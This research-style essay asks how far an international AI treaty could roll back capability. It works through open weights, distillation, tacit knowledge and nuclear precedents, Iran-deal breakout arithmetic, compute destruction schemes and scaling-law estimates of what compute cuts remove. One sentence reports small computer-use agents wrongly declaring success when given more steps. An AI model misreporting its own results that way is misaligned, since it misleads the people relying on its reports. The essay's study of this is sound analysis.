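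Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. DeepSeek and OpenAI let anyone download R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A government can order websites to stop offering such files, which would make them harder for new users to find, but it can't delete every copy that people have already downloaded.

Unreleased models are easier to withdraw, because fewer copies exist and their owners already guard them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that strong security could keep 90 to 99.9 percent of model weights from secret projects, depending on how openly companies share their research. But the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are still far from secure against national intelligence services. Even if the owner deletes every known copy of a model, a rival that has already stolen it will still have one.

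Governments could still limit the hardware that runs large models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, or 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so R1 needs at least nine of them. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would be enough to run it. At the speeds assumed earlier, they could run about 320 copies, compared with 2 million on 100,000 chips. A hardware limit therefore restricts harm that requires huge numbers of copies, such as hacking thousands of companies at once, but does little to prevent harm that requires only one good answer from the model.

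### Distillation

A developer can also gain much of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains a second model on the rest. The second model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the effect in its 2025 report on R1. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to write. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a difficult high school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which is about 20 times larger. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same small model instead of training it on these examples, it solved only 47 percent. These results cover one narrow kind of problem, but they show that a smaller model can learn a lot from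 a stronger one's answers.

The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns how much distillation occurs rather than what it achieves. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Dodge and Hochberg write that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained on Western models' outputs, but they do not measure how much this helped. They also disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim.

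The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers would then be covering four to eight months of American progress in a year, which is roughly a third to two-thirds of the American pace. The rest of their current speed would come from what they get from American companies, including distillation, published ideas and stolen secrets. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might gain only about six months, which implies that Chinese developers depend much less on American work.

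Neither estimate separates distillation from other kinds of borrowing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo points out that some borrowing requires no secrets. For example, everyone could see that Anthropic had invested heavily in coding agents and that the investment was starting to pay off. The evidence suggests that distillation helps followers stay within months of the leaders, but nobody has measured how far behind they would be without it.

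A treaty that froze the best models would also stop them from becoming better sources of training data for other models. But other developers could still catch up to the frozen models, and deleting a model would not delete its saved outputs or the models already trained on them. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained other countries, the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

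### Whether people can forget

Apart from weights, a country that wants to rebuild a lost capability needs methods and people who can make them work. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definitions of two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and passed on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. A published training method is explicit, while an engineer's sense of why a training run on 50,000 chips has started to go wrong is largely tacit.

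Methods are hard to contain. The essay on Plan A estimates how much progress in algorithms and data would leak to secret projects: 67 percent if companies published all their research, 47 percent if auditors filtered it, and 14 percent under strict secrecy. The essay's table labels these figures as the share "defended", but its totals add up only if they are the share that leaks. Even under strict secrecy, the estimated share that leaks is far larger for methods than for weights.

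Tacit skill might be easier to get rid of. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if people stopped designing them. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the bomb itself to be simple once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

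MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that documents alone were not enough to build a nuclear bomb. New designers learned judgment from experienced ones and from tests. If a generation passed without this training or tests, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to work out much of the craft again. They would still know that a bomb was possible, so nuclear weapons would be only partly uninvented.

Some later experience supports this view. In the 2000s American engineers struggled to make a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that the country had produced in the 1980s, because few records remained and most of the people who had made it were gone. This delayed work on a submarine warhead by about a year. Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns that a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn"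 weapons design. But the Fogbank engineers eventually succeeded, so the loss of skill caused only delay and expense.

The best-known counterevidence is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in under three years. But they did not have to build it, and most of the skills in MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument concern building and testing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* also lists what a country needs besides physicists, including processing plants, specialists in materials and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

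A different objection is that people can give up a technology without forgetting it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points to Teller's proposal to melt Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs, which now exists only in libraries. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, combines the two views, arguing that disarmament lasts longer if a country dismantles the whole system behind its weapons, including materials, skills, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. AI would be hard to give up in this way because people use it every day and would notice its absence.

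The argument about skill applies only weakly to AI. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American bomb, even with a stolen description of it. Some of that time went into producing plutonium, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. Still, tacit knowledge seems to have been less of an obstacle for DeepSeek. The MIRI draft would also let engineers stay in practice, since it permits supervised training runs smaller than those it bans.

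Saved model weights make know-how even harder to erase. If a model can write training code and diagnose failed runs, its weights contain some of its makers' tacit skill, and people can copy them. If governments kept engineers away from frontier training for 20 years, later engineers could relearn much of the lost skill from a saved copy of a current model.

### The Iran deal

Governments have cut a capacity before without removing the knowledge behind it. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

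| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,500 | 6,104 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg |
| Estimated breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least 12 months |

Counting centrifuges alone would have been misleading, because some could do much more work than others. Almost all of Iran's were IR-1s, an old design, but about 1,000 were newer IR-2ms. Analysts compare designs in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of separating uranium's isotopes. An IR-1 performs roughly 0.8 SWU a year and an IR-2m perhaps 4. The deal put the thousand IR-2ms in storage, and together they could do about as much work as the 5,060 IR-1s that Iran kept running.

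Breakout time here means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms at 90 percent purity:

*breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ separative work per year*

Enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes about 1,500 SWU when starting from a large stock of low-enriched uranium. The 10,200 machines running before the deal could do about 8,200 SWU a year, so they would have needed just over two months. Under the deal, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, which raises the work to about 3,900 SWU. The remaining machines could do about 4,000 SWU a year, so they would have needed about a year.

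By the same figures, breakout would have taken about four and a half months if Iran had given up the machines but kept its stock of enriched uranium, and just under six months if it had given up the stock but kept the machines running. The deal gained a full year only because it removed both.

The precedent fits AI least well here. Enriched uranium stores the work done to enrich it, and model weights store the work of training, since whoever has them can start from the finished model and train it further. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, but a country that handed over its weights could not be sure, or prove, that it had kept no copy. An agreement that cut only chips would be like an Iran deal that removed centrifuges but left the enriched uranium in place.

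The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. It was enriching uranium to 20 percent by January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. By July 2024 the American secretary of state put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025. Inspectors could not check afterwards where that uranium was.

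Iran also learned to build and run better centrifuges in those years, and its engineers would keep that knowledge even if the machines went back into storage. By early 2022 American officials had concluded that a return to the old limits would no longer restore a full year of breakout time.

### Idle chips, destroyed chips and dismantled factories

An AI agreement's breakout time depends mostly on what happens to the chips.

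| What the agreement does | What a country must do to resume | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves chips idle | Start a training run | 12 days for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s |
| Destroys chips but keeps the factories | Make and install new chips | 9 months to replace the world's stock |
| Also dismantles the factories | Rebuild the chip industry, then the chips | Perhaps a decade or more |

The nine-month figure is based on the factories continuing to expand at their recent pace. A stock that grows 2.6-fold a year doubles in about 0.73 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 2.6), so by then the factories will have made as many chips as exist today. Replacing the chips in a single large cluster would be much faster. Over the past year the factories made roughly 60,000 H100-equivalents a day, so a cluster of 100,000 is less than two days of world output. Replacing the buildings and power supply would take longer,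 if the agreement had removed those too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that larger projects take significantly longer to bring into use.

Scher and colleagues offer the figure of a decade as a possibility, but show no calculation. It is plausible, partly because MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument fits chip factories better than AI models. Intel and Samsung buy many of the same machines as TSMC and have still had trouble matching it. If TSMC's engineers dispersed for ten years, their successors would have a lot to relearn. But the world would also lose the chips it needs for all the other uses of AI.

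Breakout also gets easier the longer an agreement lasts, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a country would need to regain a given capability.

### Dry tinder

The AI Futures Project also worries about the chips that an agreement leaves unused. It calls them "dry tinder", because companies could turn them all to AI research at once if the deal collapsed. The problem is serious for the group's own Plan A, in which the world keeps building data centers while governments hold back algorithms. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo imagines companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, he says, they might be only a month away, because they would have so many more chips.

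Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works through the numbers. In the plan's scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster:

*speedup by 2033 = 5² = 25*

*speedup by 2040 = 5⁴ = 625*

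An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 14-hour figure comes from extending one rule of thumb across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, so it is little more than an illustration. But even a month, Kokotajlo's figure, would leave governments very little time to respond.

Plan A proposes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the data centers that the other built after the deal began. Under one method, chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Under the other, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its data centers, so departing staff would wreck the chips to keep the other side from seizing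 them.

The co-author's essay says the sites should be so close to the rival because, if they were farther away, the two countries might fight over the data centers, one might succeed in keeping its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportions close to those before the deal. The aim is to return both sides roughly to where they started, so this arrangement would cancel the growth in compute since the deal but not reduce capability below the original level.

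Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Plan A would make states' vulnerability to such sabotage part of a treaty and try to ensure that the destruction hurt no one.

Forethought doubts that an attack by a rival on the violator's data centers would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its new weights and algorithms, the most valuable things the data centers had produced, to somewhere safe. The rival would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by the 2030s might mean destroying most of the physical economy.

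Forethought also considers the comparison with nuclear deterrence flawed. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A it would discourage China from destroying American data centers after the United States had cheated, because China would lose its own in return. The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Under the plan's figures for 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States before the destruction and a tenth as much afterwards.

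Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying data centers would be huge and says that it should be, since otherwise governments might threaten to destroy them over a tariff. At that cost, they would do it only to stop something worse. A violation that did not frighten them enough would go ahead, but Kokotajlo argues that the world would still have gained several years to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that data centers built to be vulnerable could instead tempt a government to seize them or to destroy them in a false alarm. Unlike the weapons that nuclear deterrence relies on, these data centers could not survive a first strike.

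Forethought leans toward reversing Plan A, so that governments would stop building chips and factories but let algorithms improve slowly. A country that broke the deal would have to build data centers before it could speed up its AI development. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but objects that "you can't really uninvent algorithms", whereas a government can switch off a data center. Algorithms would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would.

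The choice depends on whether leaders would destroy much of their own economies in a crisis. They would not face that decision if the chips had never been built. This is a considerable advantage, since one of Plan A's co-authors estimates about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

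## How much capability does a cut in compute remove?

Under START I, both governments knew that destroying 50 launchers for ten-warhead missiles took 500 warheads off the count. An AI treaty could define a cut just as precisely, in chips or FLOP, but neither government could tell from that number how much less the other's AI could do.

A cut in a country's chips reduces the number of copies of a model it can run roughly in proportion, so half the chips run about half the copies. The cut also limits how capable the country's next model can be, but this effect is much weaker and harder to predict.

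### Compute as a tracker of capability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls compute "the most robust tracker of AI capabilities". It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used and a model's scores on standard benchmarks, and says the relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. The paper uses this to argue for keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. That argument is reasonable, because such groups would have thousands of times less compute than the leaders. But a halving is less than a third of one order of magnitude, and a strong correlation over a huge range can be of little use for predicting differences within a small part of it. For example, age predicts children's height very well between one and sixteen, but it helps little in guessing which of two twelve-year-olds born a month apart is taller.

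*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the best recent test of the claim. It uses the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to estimate how much of the variation came from compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation across all the models and about 45 percent among those from major developers. At the frontier it accounted for 80 to 90 percent, mainly because the compute used for the top models had grown nearly 5,000-fold.

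A correlation of 95 percent would mean that compute accounts for about 90 percent of the variation (0.95² ≈ 0.90). The two studies measure compute's share differently, but the claim seems roughly right for progress at the frontier and wrong for models in general. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival's latest model had used half as much compute as its predecessor therefore could not conclude that it was weaker.

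Compute predicts what a developer could achieve better than it predicts how any one model performs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that larger models often scored below smaller ones straight after pre-training, but that the best performance developers could reach after post-training rose steadily with compute. This helps a treaty, because governments worry about what a rival could build. But the evidence is thinner for the most advanced models. Denain (2025) points out in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that such trends leave out many of the best performers, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute their training used.

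### What a halving removes

None of these correlations gives the size of the effect. For that, researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of models trained with different amounts of compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, fell as a small power of compute:

*loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)*

Halving the compute multiplies the loss by 2^0.05, an increase of about 3.5 percent. The exponent, 0.05, comes from older methods and data, and newer ones would give a different value.

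Small differences in loss, such as an increase of 3.5 percent, can matter a great deal. GPT-4's loss was only 8 percent lower than GPT-3.5's, according to figures that overfeed.news reported from Pachocki's essay on perplexity. With an exponent of 0.05, a roughly 5.3-fold difference in compute would produce that gap, and halving compute would undo about 40 percent of it.

Benchmark scores give a second estimate. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds on MMLU-Pro, which are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Halving compute therefore subtracts 0.24 (0.79 × log₁₀ 2), which lowers a score of 50 percent to about 44 percent.

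Ho and colleagues provide a third, using the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in its original units:

*capability lost = 0.168 × ln(factor by which training compute falls)*

Halving compute removes 0.168 × 0.69, or 0.12 units of capability. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so this is about two and a half months of progress. The figure of 0.168 is an average, and the separate results for the three Llama generations range from 1.8 to 3 months per halving. The scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, so units can be roughly converted into the length of task a model can complete.

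| Cut in training compute | Rise in loss | Score of a model that had 50% on MMLU-Pro | Frontier progress lost | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | 0.5% | 49% | 12 days | 6% shorter |
| Half | 3.5% | 44% | 2.5 months | 35% shorter |
| Nine-tenths | 12% | 31% | 8.4 months | 76% shorter |

The time horizons are the least certain figures because they combine two fitted trends, and the models used to fit the second differed in methods as well as compute. All the figures assume that methods stay the same, but better algorithms would soon offset the smaller cuts.

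START I's first stage cut each side's warheads by roughly a tenth, from more than 10,000 to 9,150. Cutting training compute by a similar share would set a country's progress back by 12 days. Governments might still want such a cut as a first test of whether they could work together, but it would do almost nothing for their security.

The same cut in compute also removes more capability from some models than from others. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on a new way of training models, treats a benchmark's error rate as a power of training compute. Under that rule, going from 80 to 90 percent takes the same multiple of compute as going from 98 to 99, because both halve the errors. A cut that doubled the errors would lower the score of a model at 90 percent by ten points and that of a model at 99 percent by only one. The paper also reports that its own model scored about eight times as high on its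 measure of efficiency as the next-best model it compared, so a better training recipe made about as much difference as halving compute three times.

### Smooth averages and sudden failures

Averages over many questions change gradually as compute falls, but a particular ability may disappear more suddenly. One reason is that errors add up over a long task. If a model must complete 100 steps in a row and has a 1 percent chance of failing each one, it finishes 37 percent of the time. If halving compute lowers its log-odds of success on each step by 0.24, the chance of failing a step rises to just under 1.3 percent, and the model finishes 28 percent of the time. After a tenfold cut, it would finish only 11 percent of the time, although it would still get nearly 98 percent of the steps right.

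Another reason is that tasks of similar difficulty tend to become possible at about the same time. The formula behind the index gives each benchmark an S-shaped curve, and Ho and colleagues explain that its slope depends on how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies. When the tasks are all about equally hard, the curve is steep. With a slope of 20, a halving of compute could take a model from 76 percent to 24 percent if it started just above the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 2, the same halving would take it from 53 percent to 47. (These slopes are only illustrations.)

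For some dangerous tasks, only complete success counts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated cyberattack with 32 milestones on the way to a final objective. A model that reaches 31 of them gets a nearly perfect score, but its attack has failed. A modest cut in compute might therefore remove a dangerous ability entirely, or leave it intact because the model had skill to spare. Negotiators would have to test that ability directly to find out which.

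### Longer reasoning and more attempts

The simplest way for a country that lost training compute to get more out of its models would be to run them more times on each problem. A model that solves a hard problem in 5 percent of attempts has a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 14 independent attempts. If halving its training compute lowered its log-odds of success by 0.24, it would succeed in about 4 percent of attempts and need 18 of them to do as well. Four extra attempts would therefore make up for the lost compute, as long as somebody could tell which attempt had worked.

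Recent experiments confirm that extra inference can help a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave up to 12 frontier models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens on seven benchmarks. The models could summarize their earlier work when their context windows filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of command-line work. Larger budgets also helped substantially on hacking tasks, but less on the other benchmarks.

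Newer models usually solved harder problems at large budgets, and solved them more reliably. A treaty that froze training would therefore leave countries with the models that gain most from extra inference. But some of these results come from favorable conditions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct. A hacker can similarly see whether an attack worked, but a scientist may wait years to learn whether a new theory is right. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems.

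Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out how much repeated attempts should help. If one team makes n independent attempts at a problem and another makes m with the same model, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all. The first team therefore has the better answer with this probability:

*probability = n ÷ (n + m)*

A team with twice as much compute as its opponent wins two times in three, and a team with ten times as much wins ten times in eleven. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system.

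The researchers then compared this standard with four AI agents that could learn from their earlier attempts. The agents worked on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, with up to 100 million tokens per session. All four kept improving, and several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that, so starting afresh would have used the tokens better. In long programming contests, the best human contestants overtook the agents within days because the humans kept learning about the problem. The agents ran on models that have since been superseded, and the newest models may keep learning for longer.

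Extra inference sometimes achieves very little. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose task was to improve another model, the kind of work many proposals aim to slow. On an easy programming benchmark, they gained a point for every 0.9 million extra tokens. On a hard mathematics contest, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents spent the tokens refining their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

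Small models seem to stop benefiting from extra time even sooner. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the step limit for such models from 15 to 100, and most improved little or not at all. They ran out of steps less often but wrongly declared success more often. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models may abandon correct answers when they reason for too long. So on the small clusters that a treaty would leave unmonitored, running a weak model for longer may not make it as capable as a strong one.

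How cheaply a country can replace training with inference also depends on how much it uses the model. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), which considers stopping training early and making up for it later, gives a condition for saving compute overall. In simplified form:

*affordable rise in inference per token = share of training saved × training FLOP ÷ original inference FLOP*

The rise is a multiple of the original inference cost. If a developer had planned to spend equal amounts on training and inference, halving its training budget would let it spend 1.5 times as much on each token before it used up the saving. If it had planned to spend only a tenth as much on inference as on training, it could spend six times as much on each token. Replacing training this way would soon become expensive for a model with a billion users, but a government that wanted answers to a few military or scientific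 questions could afford very large amounts of inference for each one.

Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained the same model with different amounts of compute, so their results don't show how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. They do suggest that extra attempts could offset a halving of training compute on problems where success is easy to recognize. Extra inference is a much weaker substitute when a task needs an approach that the model doesn't generate.

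### Uneven abilities

Any single figure for the capability a cut removes also hides large differences between tasks. By September 2026, the best models had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of problems that challenge expert mathematicians, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, the leading model on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a professional.

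OpenAI found a similar gap inside its own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 79 percent of those that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models on the organization's own tasks. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

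If the MMLU-Pro slope applied to all of these tasks, halving training compute would lower the FrontierMath score by less than 2 points, the two OpenAI figures by about 4 points each, and the Remote Labor Index score by more than 5. The real slopes surely differ. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with its index, but the lowest was 0.46, even though the index is built from those benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling* separated benchmark results into several underlying abilities and found that only one clearly rose with training compute.

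This makes it difficult to say how much a step achieves. A government worried about cyberattacks and one worried about automated AI research could reasonably disagree about whether the same halving of compute had achieved anything. They could still agree on a cut without settling this, as the parties to START I agreed on limits on warheads without agreeing on how a nuclear war would go. But each government would need its own tests to decide whether the cut was large enough.

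### One reduction step

The cuts discussed so far apply to training compute. A treaty that counted chips would instead reduce a country's total compute, and the country could choose which uses to cut.

Take a country with 1 million equal chips, of which 200,000 train models and 800,000 do everything else. A 50 percent cut leaves it with 500,000. It can take the entire loss from the other chips, keep all 200,000 in training, and build its next model exactly as planned. The cut reaches training only when fewer than 200,000 chips remain:

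*largest cut that spares training = 1 − (training chips + other chips the country must keep) ÷ all chips*

Suppose a country has 1 million chips and uses 200,000 of them for training. If it can do without all the others, it can lose 80 percent of its chips without reducing the number used for training. If it needs 400,000 of the others for hospitals, businesses and the army, it can lose only 40 percent. A 50 percent cut would then leave 100,000 chips for training, half as many as before.

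The result is very different for a country that uses 800,000 of its million chips for training. It has only 200,000 others to give up, so any cut above 20 percent takes chips from training. The table converts lost training chips into months of frontier progress, using the slope from Ho and colleagues. It assumes that both countries put training ahead of all other uses and keep their training runs the same length.

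| Cut in all chips | Chips left | Setback with 200,000 chips in training | Setback with 800,000 chips in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | None | None |
| 50% | 500,000 | None | 1.7 months |
| 80% | 200,000 | None | 5.1 months |
| 90% | 100,000 | 2.5 months | 7.6 months |

The second country can avoid even these setbacks by training for longer. A run that takes 90 days on 800,000 chips would take 144 days on 500,000.

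In a 50 percent cut, the first country gives up 500,000 of the 800,000 chips that run its models. If each chip can run 20 copies, the total falls from 16 million copies to 6 million. That is a large loss for an economy that depends on those copies, and it would also limit a hacking campaign or an automated research program. The effect on a single hard problem would be smaller. If the country used all of these chips on one problem, it could make three attempts for every eight it made before. By the formula from Liu and colleagues, the original 800,000 chips would find a better answer than the remaining 300,000 eight times in eleven.

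Real developers fall between the two examples. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its computing power that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development. It could therefore have lost half its chips and kept all its research going if it had stopped serving customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power at about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. If Anthropic's chips were divided in the same proportion, a 50 percent cut would have removed at least 17 percent of its research chips.

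Training finished models accounts for a minority of that research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, its final runs needed the equivalent of about 84,000 chips working all year, less than 5 percent of its total. A 95 percent cut would in principle have left enough chips for those runs, but none for the experiments OpenAI uses to decide what to train. A cut of that size would therefore reduce capability mainly by slowing the search for better methods, and nobody has measured how large that effect is.

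A country has more room to adjust to a cut than a company does. Epoch AI thinks the five leading American labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its central estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 11 million of the 16 million then running worldwide, or around 71 percent. If the United States had given up half of these companies' computing power, the remaining 5.7 million H100-equivalents would have been almost enough for all five labs to carry on as before.

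Switching chips from inference to training or research has drawbacks, however. Customers pay for much of the research, and a government that shut down ordinary services to protect training would be unpopular. Some chips are much better suited to inference than to training. Epoch AI also notes that developers may not control the chips that cloud companies use to run their models, and so may be unable to switch those chips to research. A government could order the cloud companies to hand them over, but it would have to break contracts.

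Equal percentage cuts would therefore have unequal effects. A country that used more of its chips for training would lose capability first, and each side would have a reason to move chips into inference before the baseline was set. The parties could separately limit the chips used for training, but inspectors would then have to determine how each chip was being used, which a simple chip count doesn't require.

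### Setting the size of a step

If the aim were to set the best models back by a year, the slope from Ho and colleagues gives a sense of the cut required:

*factor by which training compute must fall = e^(0.55 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 26*

The separate Llama results range from 16 to 98. At the central figure, the country with 200,000 training chips would have to cut its total stock of chips by more than 99 percent, to about 7,600. The country with 800,000 training chips would have to cut its total stock by 97 percent, to about 30,000. These figures assume that training runs don't get longer, inference doesn't increase and algorithms don't improve. Any of these changes would make the necessary cut larger.

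They also extrapolate a trend measured on a few Llama models well beyond its data, so negotiators would need better evidence. A developer could train the same near-frontier model three times, with the full amount of compute, half of it and a tenth of it, and give each version the same care in post-training. The two extra runs would together use 60 percent as much compute as the original. Testers would then give each version budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on the tasks that worry governments, including hacking, AI research and long projects with no clear right answer. McFadyen and colleagues already recommend reporting capability across a range of inference budgets. Adding a range of training budgets would show how much extra inference makes up for a given cut in training compute, and on which tasks no amount does.

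Barnett and Scher list the viability of compute governance and the implications of inference scaling among about 400 open research questions. This experiment would help with both. If the half-compute model matched the original after 30 percent more attempts, a halving would be too small to serve as a step. If it failed at automated research however much inference compute it used, a halving might matter a great deal.

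The parties would also need to know how each country divides its chips among final training runs, experiments and inference. Denain and Wu had data for only three companies, and they hope that larger developers will disclose more when they go public. The parties could instead exchange these figures for a year before setting a baseline. They could then choose a cut large enough to reduce the compute used for training even if each side moved every chip it could spare to training.
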